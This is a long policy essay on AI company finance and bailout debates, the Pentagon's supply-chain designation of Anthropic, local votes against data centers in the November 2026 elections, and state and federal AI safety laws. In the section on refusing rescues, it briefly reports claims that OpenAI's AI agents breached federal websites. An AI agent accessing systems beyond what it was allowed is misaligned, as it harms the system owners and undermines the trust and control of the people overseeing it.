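Investors can't easily tell who would bear the losses. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the technology companies, data center developers, utilities and investment vehicles involved. Much of that is presumably safe, since it includes loans to some of the world's most profitable companies. But Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that the lack of clear information could make a market fall worse. In a survey in September and October, 20 of 23 market contacts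 (87%) named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring.

### The dispute over a rescue

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested in an interview with the Wall Street Journal that the government might provide a "federal backstop", a promise to step in if a company cannot meet its commitments. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that the government was not offering a bailout, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from the idea. The affair lasted only a few days, according to *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht.

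Leicht doubts that OpenAI was mainly after a bailout, and thinks it gained more from seeming too big to fail. Officials who believed its failure would cause a stock market crash had a reason to keep helping it with permits and other policies. Investors who expected a rescue would also be more willing to finance its data centers, much as lenders once gave large banks cheap loans. On this account, Friar's remark hurt OpenAI because it forced the White House to rule out a bailout, when the unspoken possibility of one had been helping the company.

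In 2026 the discussion turned to public ownership. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in companies that develop or use AI and could pay the returns to American households. In early June Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Days later President Trump confirmed that his administration was also considering taking stakes (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Under one plan OpenAI would donate shares, an idea that White House officials had reportedly discussed with Altman for more than a year.

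OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. At the end of September, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies, but when asked about taking shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He pointed to the government's 10% stake in the chip maker Intel, which he said had gained the government about $60 billion.

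Owning shares in AI companies would not necessarily give the government more control over them. The government could reshape AIG in 2008 because the company needed saving, but a healthy company that gives away 5% of its shares keeps control of its decisions. The government would also have a financial reason to avoid rules that reduce AI profits, as would households if they came to expect a yearly payment. A 50% stake could give the government much more say over how a company behaves, but the government would also bear half the loss from any rule that lowered the company's value.

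Critics of the industry wanted the government to rule out a rescue before anyone asked for one. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer warned that the AI boom increasingly resembled a speculative bubble and urged policymakers to prepare to resist demands for bailouts if it burst. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that Democrats could win a lasting majority by refusing to bail out AI companies. They think President Obama's administration was damaged by the perception that he had saved the bankers and left ordinary people to fend for themselves.

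Schiff made his case in November 2026, soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal. He wrote that the AI sector had lost $500 billion in value in the scandal's first six days. Companies and investors might be taking large risks because they expected a rescue like the one in 2008, and he wanted Congress to tell them plainly that none would come. He also wanted regulators to reduce risk and debt before a crisis, at regional banks and pension funds as well as the largest banks.

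A promise not to rescue a company is easier to make before a crisis than to keep during one. In 2008 the House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue, then approved a revised version a few days later. Investors know this, so a promise by today's Congress may do little to change their expectations. Limits on companies' debt would make the promise more believable, because a company's failure would then do less damage.

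### Would one failure spread?

A run can bring down several banks within days. The failure of an AI developer would probably spread more slowly, through long-term contracts.

Suppose an AI developer rents computing power from a large cloud company, which leases the data center from a builder that borrowed to construct it. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses a customer but still owes rent. A company such as Microsoft could absorb a considerable loss and keep paying rent, so the builder's lenders would still be repaid. If the developer had leased the data center directly, or if the cloud company were financially weak, the loss would reach the builder and its lenders much sooner.

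Large technology companies may end up covering the losses of weaker ones, so their risks are greater than their balance sheets suggest, according to the Fed report covered in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The report also describes companies that own shares in their customers. If such a customer failed, its supplier would lose an investment as well as future sales.

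The Fed nevertheless described the banking system as sound and resilient. Its yearly stress tests cover the largest banks' exposures, but not the life insurers and private funds that hold much of the riskier debt. These lenders have usually committed their money for longer than a bank's overnight lenders, so a sudden run is less likely. But they can still refuse new loans, and companies that need to borrow for their next data centers would then have to stop building.

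Customers could recover more easily than lenders, since many could switch to another company's model. Sacks made a similar point when he distinguished the country's need for AI from its need for OpenAI. Leicht agrees in principle but doubts the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's failure, because so many companies have contracts with OpenAI and investors treat it as a stand-in for AI as a whole.

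He also thinks much of the investment would survive, because some of the money is for unbuilt data centers and unshipped chips, and other companies could use the existing equipment. That is true of buildings and power connections, but chips lose value as better ones appear. If a general fall in demand had caused the failure, few companies would buy the old chips.

The case for an emergency rescue is therefore weaker for one AI developer than it was for a large bank. A slump across the industry would be more serious, because it would hit share prices, construction and several kinds of lenders at once. The government could respond without saving any particular company, for example by lending to solvent banks or cutting taxes for households.

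### Refusing a rescue while sparing companies rules

Officials can refuse to rescue a company and still decline to regulate it, which is roughly the Trump administration's position. Sacks ruled out a bailout, while Trump, in the interview about public stakes, repeated his opposition to AI regulation, saying that regulation could put companies out of business. In 2008, by contrast, the government gave Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley access to emergency support and supervised them more closely.

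Fear of a fall in investment or share prices may lead officials both to rescue companies and to spare them rules. Leicht imagines a company's supporters asking a president, "Do you really want to preside over a huge stock market crash". That question can discourage officials from making a new rule even when nobody expects a bailout.

But when a government considers a rescue, it has to ask what would happen if the company collapsed, whereas for a proposed rule it has to ask how much investment would fall. Most rules would leave the company in business. In Furman's simulation, the whole boom has added about 0.6% to GDP. If the effects were proportional, a rule that removed a tenth of the boom would lower GDP by about 0.06%. Share prices might react more sharply, particularly if investors took the rule as a sign of others to come. A company that relies on new loans would also be more vulnerable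 than one that can fund its own spending.

Trump separates regulation from punishment. When the interviewer asked about reports that OpenAI's AI agents had breached federal websites, he said companies could face penalties "that are not going to be acceptable to them". He added that he did not have to destroy the industry.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon had already penalized a leading AI company while the military was using its technology. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from government work on security grounds (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

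Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

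The military meanwhile used Claude in a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) recounts that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The government was treating Anthropic's influence over Claude as a danger, but The Next Web reported in June that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school.

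Relations between the government and the company did not break down entirely. Trump had dinner with Amodei two days after the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, and praised his intelligence the next day. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) argues that governments and AI companies are not simply rivals, because they often strengthen and constrain each other at the same time. A government may rely on a company for military tools while pressuring it through contracts, lawsuits or access to electricity. The company can in turn threaten to move elsewhere or withhold information about its models.

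The dispute is good evidence against the claim that a government cannot act against a company whose technology it uses. But acting was easier here because the Pentagon could turn to other AI developers for future work, and officials could issue the designation without a new law from Congress. Anthropic could also keep selling to most private customers, so the potential harm to the wider economy was small. The military's continued use of Claude suggests that replacing it at once would have been harder than labeling Anthropic a risk.

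The case is much weaker evidence of what voters can achieve. The Pentagon penalized a company for asking for limits because it wanted to protect its own freedom to use AI, which is nearly the reverse of what most critics of the industry want. The California ruling shows that courts may block a penalty they see as punishment for a company's opinions. A general safety law would be less open to that objection, but it would affect every leading developer at once, so officials would have much more reason to worry about investment and share prices.

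## The November 2026 elections and the market fall that followed

In the elections of November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data center development in 40 of 41 local contests. They also elected governors in Texas, Ohio and Georgia who had promised to restrict data centers. Two days later the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell 4.4%. Politicians who had won by criticizing the industry now had to decide what to do while investors were selling, which is close to the situation Block and Lindblom described.

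### Why people object to data centers

The opposition grew out of disputes over particular sites. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects as in all of 2025. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) takes these figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes. The figures combine blocked and delayed projects, so they don't show how much construction opponents stopped for good.

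Most complaints are about living near a data center or paying for its power. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, lists rising electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution from gas generators, often at sites that employ few people once built. A nurse practitioner who lives across from a data center in Granbury, Texas, described constant noise and said data centers took 2.5 million gallons of water a day from the local river and lake. She spoke at an event for Gina Hinojosa, then the Democratic candidate for governor, according to the campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

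Some of the anger is about AI itself. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports a discussion among pollsters, academics and campaign advisers a week after the vote. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, had heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When he explained that data centers also support services such as Netflix, some replied that those already worked well enough. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily linked the mood to years of distrust of social media companies and to AI executives' own warnings about job losses. Young union members in Michigan had told Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, that they feared for the careers they were just starting.

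Polls show broad opposition to new data centers. In March, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area. In a national exit poll in November, 76% of voters opposed a new one in their community (Kearney and Crooks, 2026, *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*). In an October poll by the University of Houston, 79% of likely Texas voters supported limits on the number of data centers in the state. In another October poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

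Politicians responded before the election. In July, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, issued the first statewide moratorium on the largest new data centers. President Trump warned in August that places that refused data centers risked becoming "backwards and poor", but by October he was suggesting that companies pay local people a "dividend". In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate for governor, David Crowley, first opposed a moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent.

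### What voters decided

The local measures varied widely in strength. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, found that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed development and defeated 13 that would have helped it.

| Outcome | Kind of measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved a limit | Full ban | 5 |
| | Partial ban | 12 |
| | Six-month moratorium | 3 |
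| | Zoning rules | 2 |
| | Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 |
| | Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 |
| | Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Voters rejected a measure that favored development | Non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| | Rezoning of residential land for industry | 4 |
| | Permission to build in a particular area | 1 |
| | Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 |
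| Voters rejected a limit | Review requirement for certain developments | 1 |

Twenty of these measures ban or suspend at least some construction, while nine have no legal force. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters limited development in 46 of 47 contests across the year and lists four more votes for December.

These places were not a random sample of the country. Ohio alone held 21 of the 41 contests. In September, citizens' petitions had put 31 of the 38 measures then listed for the year on the ballot, as Byrne (2026) reported in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, so opponents had already organized in most of the places that voted. A town that wanted a data center for its tax revenue would have had little reason to hold a vote. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican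 areas among those that passed restrictions, which suggests that the Democrats' good year does not fully explain the results.

Candidates critical of data centers also did well in the larger races. Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a Data Center Watch count that found 32 of 34 winning governors supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms had campaigned for a statewide pause.

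### Did AI decide the elections?

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In Cygnal's post-election poll, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

The questions probably measured different things. A voter who has to name one issue may choose the cost of living but also call data centers a major factor because they raise electricity bills. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll before the election, 42% of registered voters said limiting data center construction was very important or their most important issue, but ABC News reported that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents in Cygnal's poll placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug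 companies.

The Democrats' victories are hard to attribute to data centers. The party took both houses of Congress and gained at least 262 seats in state legislatures, many in places with no large dispute over data centers. Newsweek found that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose than those who opposed them, but the supporters tended to be Republicans, who lost seats for many reasons.

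Texas was also not a simple contest between a supporter and an opponent. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had signed a 20-year tax break for large data centers in 2015, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development". By the summer of 2026 he wanted to end the tax break. On August 3 he halted new connections to the state's power grid and ordered an audit of the projects seeking them. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that the pause could delay about 300 large data centers but did not apply to many others. On September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data center projects. He still lost to a candidate who said he would drop the pause as soon as the election was over.

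The candidates' changes of position are better evidence than the election results for Culpepper's theory that business loses power when voters pay attention. Abbott and Crowley, who belonged to different parties, both moved toward restrictions while they needed votes.

### What Hinojosa promised in Texas

Reports of Hinojosa's promise differ mainly over when the halt would end. In July she called on Abbott to stop approvals "until a legislative session that puts Texans first". In August her campaign's statement, *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan* (2026), called for a moratorium until the legislature "can meet to put in place real protections". Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, wrote that the halt would last until the legislature met in January. Kearney and Crooks reported that it would last until new laws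 passed.

The second reading is more plausible. The legislature convenes on January 12, 2027, and Hinojosa takes office on January 19, so a halt that ended when legislators met would be over before she could impose it. She also told a local television station that she would keep "a moratorium or ban in place until we pass those laws". She said the halt would apply to "any new permits", which would leave existing data centers running and, on its face, would not stop builders who already have permits.

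She therefore promised a temporary, conditional halt, which would slow construction in order to steer it. The laws she wants would end subsidies, require union labor and ban the nondisclosure agreements that developers use to keep projects secret. Companies would have to prove that households would not pay more for power or water. Communities would get a say over where data centers go, and water contracts that threatened the local supply would become unenforceable.

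As governor, she can replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs the environmental and utility regulators on her own, but the rest requires legislation. Democrats won the Texas House, and 23 state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, already back a bill to repeal the tax exemption. The exemption will cost the state $3.2 billion over two years, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

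The halt's effect would depend on how long it lasted. A halt from when she took office until the legislative session ended in mid-2027 would last about five months. Laws passed in that session would generally not take effect until September 1, and a halt until then would last more than seven months. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks that a hold of more than six months would cause extended delays, according to *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026).

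### How much capacity is exposed

Estimates of Texas's share of future data centers range from about a quarter to two-fifths because they cover different periods. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites CNN's estimate that Texas has a quarter of the country's planned AI construction. Wells Fargo estimated the state's share at 27% of all planned capacity, measured by electricity demand. SemiAnalysis put it at 41% of the new capacity due in 2028 alone.

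Democrats also won the governor's races in Ohio, Georgia and Arizona, the three states that ranked next for new data center capacity. Curi reports that nearly two-thirds of the capacity due in 2028 could face delays. That is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the winners in Ohio and Georgia had not yet said exactly what they would do. Companies had already begun building most of the data centers due in 2027.

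A much larger number from Texas is less useful. The state's grid operator was tracking data center requests for more than 400 gigawatts, roughly enough to power the entire American South. Developers could not build anything close to that in the near future, so a halt that removed half of these requests might have little effect on construction.

### What campaign money achieved

The AI industry had prepared for the elections. Leading the Future, a political network that supports candidates friendly to AI, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Brookings later put its funds at $140 million, including a reported $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Employees of the leading AI companies organized one of the groups opposing it, the Guardrails Alliance, which relied on small donations.

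The network didn't stop many of the industry's critics from winning. In several congressional districts, Democratic groups ran ads attacking Republicans for a 2025 vote to weaken state AI laws, and Democrats took seats in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. AI safety advocates also won or were close to winning House races in Colorado and Minnesota.

But critics of data centers had plenty of money, even if the Guardrails Alliance did not, so this was not a case of a poorly funded movement beating a rich industry. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Leading the Future also supported candidates in both parties, so its spending may achieve more when Congress writes detailed rules than it did on election night.

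The largest individual sums are hard to interpret. Elon Musk, whose companies were planning data centers in Texas, spent about $224 million on politics there, including about $212 million to support Ken Paxton, the losing Republican Senate candidate. But Musk had many reasons besides AI to prefer Republicans.

Political spending by wealthy technology figures appeared to have more success in California. Proposition 40, a 5% tax on people and trusts with more than $1 billion in assets, was heading for defeat the morning after the election. Technology figures had paid for much of the campaign against it, but the campaign also had other funders, and prominent Democrats such as Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax. The result suggests that voters who distrust AI companies will not necessarily support every measure that would cost the companies' owners money.

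### Three days on the stock market

Investors at first welcomed the results. On Wednesday, November 4, the S&P 500 rose 1.6% and the Dow rose 3%, its best performance after a midterm election in 44 years. Oil prices had fallen sharply, and investors seemed to hope that a divided government would mean steadier policy, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

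Shares of companies that depend on data center construction were already falling. The power producer Vistra lost 14% that Wednesday, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lost 13%. But shares rose at some of the large technology companies that pay for data centers. Overnight the selling spread to Asia, where South Korea's main index closed down more than 5%.

On Thursday the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. The closing figures in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) show that suppliers lost the most. The chip designers AMD and Nvidia fell 17.3% and 9.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each fell between 2% and 4%. This pattern is consistent with investors fearing a drop in construction, because suppliers would lose sales while their customers would keep money they had planned to spend.

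Share prices recovered a little on Friday, when the Nasdaq rose 1.09% and the S&P 500 rose 0.31%, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). The Nasdaq regained less than a fifth of Thursday's loss. Because of Wednesday's rally, the S&P 500 finished the week only about 2.5% below its level on election day.

The fall probably had other causes besides the elections. Investors knew most of the results on Wednesday, when the market as a whole rose. Weak earnings added to Thursday's losses at the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm. AI shares had also risen so far that modest bad news could cause a large drop. Vistra and Vertiv fell on Wednesday, which is stronger evidence that investors feared moratoriums in particular.

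Output and employment had not yet fallen along with share prices. Data released the same Thursday showed fewer Americans filing for unemployment benefits. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, estimated that the United States would lose at least 10% of its planned AI data centers and that up to 20% would wait much longer for approval. He also lowered his forecast for growth in the industry's spending after 2027. But *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that he still expected the largest companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. By Friday he was calling the market fall an overreaction.

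To the extent that the elections caused the fall, investors thought a backlash could affect AI companies and that voters had some power over construction. The fall also gave officials a reason not to use that power.

### How politicians and companies responded

Trump made the economic argument directly, writing on Thursday that the market had crashed because Democrats "had a big Tuesday" and telling Americans that their retirement savings had fallen as a result. The next day he declared himself "100% in favor" of what he calls super intelligence. He had supported the industry all along, but the fall gave him a new way to blame its critics.

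At least one prominent Republican called for stricter limits after the fall. On November 11, six days later, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium on data centers, according to *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026). Hawley had criticized technology companies for years, so he is not typical of his party. Still, his decision suggests that fear of a market crash did not control every official.

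Hinojosa softened her tone and seems to have been preparing to bargain. "It is not that I hate data centers", she told CNN, adding that she hated the way they were taking advantage of Texas. She also called the state pro-business and said she looked forward to working with Musk if Texans benefited. She did not withdraw the moratorium in any of the remarks that Mesa quotes, and her demand for new laws had been part of the promise from the beginning.

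In Wisconsin, Crowley was already discussing terms for developers on the day of the fall. His ideas included making them disclose their water and energy use, requiring local support for each project and protecting households from the cost of its power. These were milder than the moratorium he had supported during the campaign. One interview is not enough to tell whether falling share prices had influenced him or he had supported the moratorium only to win.

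Abbott made the clearest retreat. On November 13 his office told the environmental regulator that the grid operator had finished collecting information from data center projects. By November 16 the regulator was issuing permits again, although the operator was not due to publish its findings until December 10. One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas plant to serve a $24 billion data center project by Musk's SpaceX.

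Abbott's reversal is weaker evidence for the theory of structural power than it might seem. Hinojosa had predicted it months before the market fell, and Abbott, who had just lost, no longer needed voters or a strong economy to keep his job. A simpler explanation is that he meant the pause to last only through the election. The reversal does show that a restriction can be fragile when it rests on one official's order. A law passed by the legislature would have been harder to undo in two weeks.

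Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought Abbott's late permits would lead Democrats to demand a firmer stand from Hinojosa and make an early deal with developers less likely.

Companies offered concessions but also issued warnings. On November 5 OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked governments for "clear rules for how the industry builds". The same day Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, said that moratoriums would have "real world consequences", such as lost tax revenue. A day earlier Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, had said that every large cloud company was considering whether to build outside the United States.

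McCormick's remark is an example of structural power. OpenAI's request for rules is harder to interpret. The company may have accepted that voters would get some restrictions, or it may have wanted to help write them. Hinojosa had raised the second possibility in August, when data center companies welcomed Abbott's guidelines. She thought their approval showed that the guidelines served the companies rather than Texans.

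By the end of November, the market fall had led the election winners to bargain more than to give in. But most of them had not taken office, and a governor-elect can easily stand by a promise she can't yet carry out. That will be harder in 2027, when a halt in Texas could mean losing construction jobs and tax revenue.

### Would limits on buildings change AI?

Even a firm halt in one state might mainly move construction elsewhere. Politico's reporters, quoted by Mathis, thought the results were unlikely to stop the spread of data centers but could make them more expensive, and that large companies might turn to states with fewer restrictions. Companies can avoid a ban in an Ohio town especially easily if a neighboring town has land and power. Texas is harder to replace because companies have found plentiful energy and cheap land there. According to Curi, most political analysts do not expect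 Democrats to block construction permanently.

Companies that build elsewhere would still have to accept some of what voters wanted. If several states make developers pay for the power and water their data centers use, a developer can't avoid those costs by moving from one of these states to another. For someone worried about an electricity bill, that would be a success even if the number of data centers stayed the same.

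None of the measures on November 3 dealt with how companies train, test or sell AI models. Delays in building data centers could slow the development of new models if computing power became scarce, but companies would choose what to give up, and could keep their existing data centers for training the most capable models while raising the price of ordinary use. Many of the data centers due in 2027 were already under construction, so a shortage caused by these elections would probably not appear before 2028.

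## Laws on AI models in the United States and the European Union

Legislators had been trying to regulate AI models directly for more than two years before the November 2026 elections. In 2024, California's governor vetoed the first major bill. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws, and the European Union has begun to apply its AI Act. Congress has refused to stop the states from regulating AI but has not passed its own law on the most capable models.

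### California's first attempt

California's SB 1047 would have covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and at least $100 million of computing power. Before training one, developers would have needed a safety plan, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have required them to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

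The bill would also have required companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers were. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, reports that experts thought even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Critics focused on the shutdown requirement. They called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, because a developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

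Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after the lobbying and the letter from members of Congress described earlier. He objected that a law covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. This can't have been his only reason, because the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models and imposes most of its duties only on companies with high revenue.

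Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and others check what the companies report.

### What California and New York enacted

In July 2025, state senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the experts' report to rewrite SB 53, another of his bills, as a transparency bill. Legislators removed its requirement for outside audits before the final vote. They also dropped a plan to let the attorney general update the law's definitions, leaving those updates to the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

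SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. Catastrophic risks include any foreseeable risk that a model could help kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Developers must follow their own frameworks and may not mislead the public about whether they do.

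Smaller developers of frontier models do not need a framework, but they too must publish a report on each new model before releasing it. All frontier developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also bars them from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. An early version included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but the final law has neither. CSIS reports that the audits met fierce opposition. The bill the legislature passed would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The final law relies on disclosure, as California's does, and has much lower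 fines. It takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Safety plan and shutdown ability before training | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
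| Outside audits | Every year | Optional | Optional |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines show how much weaker the enacted laws are. If a company had spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model, a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost it $100 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, though a court could find several violations. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

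Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, resembles the California and New York laws but also requires large developers to undergo independent audits. Legislators in those two states had dropped the same requirement a year earlier.

### The attempt to stop the states

Technology companies argue that they cannot work under a patchwork of state laws. "It's going to slow us in the race against China", said Josh Vlasto, a founder of the political network Leading the Future, in an article reprinted by BusinessGhana as *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. The companies preferred that the federal government remove the states' power to regulate AI.

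Congress could block state AI laws through preemption, in which a federal law overrides them, or through a moratorium, which would not require a federal standard to replace them (Center for American Progress, 2025). In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. It would have covered most laws that restricted AI models or systems, but not those that made AI easier to adopt.

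Many Republicans disliked the moratorium too. Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* describes how Republican states were writing their own rules for technology companies, and how their governors defended those rules against the White House. Senators tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years, but the compromise collapsed. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

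That margin overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once he knew it would lose. The vote was still a serious defeat for the industry, because the moratorium was part of a bill that the president badly wanted and his party had the votes to pass.

In December 2025 President Trump tried again, this time without Congress. He signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht saw the order as an attempt to give the industry what Congress had refused it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states could keep legislating unless the courts or the loss of funds stopped them. Hochul signed RAISE that December, and Illinois passed its law the following spring.

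Companies also went to court. At the end of December, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to disclose what data they train on. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

The administration's opposition to regulation weakened briefly in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said officials were considering an order that would make companies prove such models safe before release. But the order Trump signed in June made safety reviews voluntary. Ten days later, the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos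 and another Anthropic model, Fable. The administration was thus willing to restrict particular models on security grounds, even though it would not impose a general safety test.

### Audits in return for preemption

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft compromise bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors within a year and every six months after that. The auditors would have checked whether a company was obeying the law and whether its safety measures were adequate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for each day of a violation.

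In return, states would have been barred for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but they could still have regulated how companies sell and use AI. Trahan's office said in a document that the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general would have helped to enforce the federal rules.

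The line between developing a model and using it would have been hard to draw. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to treat children differently could count as a rule about use. But if a company could comply only by retraining its model, it might argue that the state was regulating development.

Safety groups criticized the draft. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. His group had already begun an advertising campaign against preemption in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and more detailed rules on audits and incident reports.

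Some former critics then welcomed the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His remark appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from Lori Trahan's office, which does not represent opinion as a whole. Even in that collection, Bullock thought the bill would be hard to pass, and one research institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

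The House plans of November 2026 would give the states even more authority by leaving their stricter laws in force. The Clean Air Act similarly sets a federal minimum that states may exceed. If Congress allowed 15 days for reporting an incident and New York allowed 72 hours, a company covered by both laws would have to meet New York's deadline. Companies would gain a common minimum but not the single set of rules they wanted.

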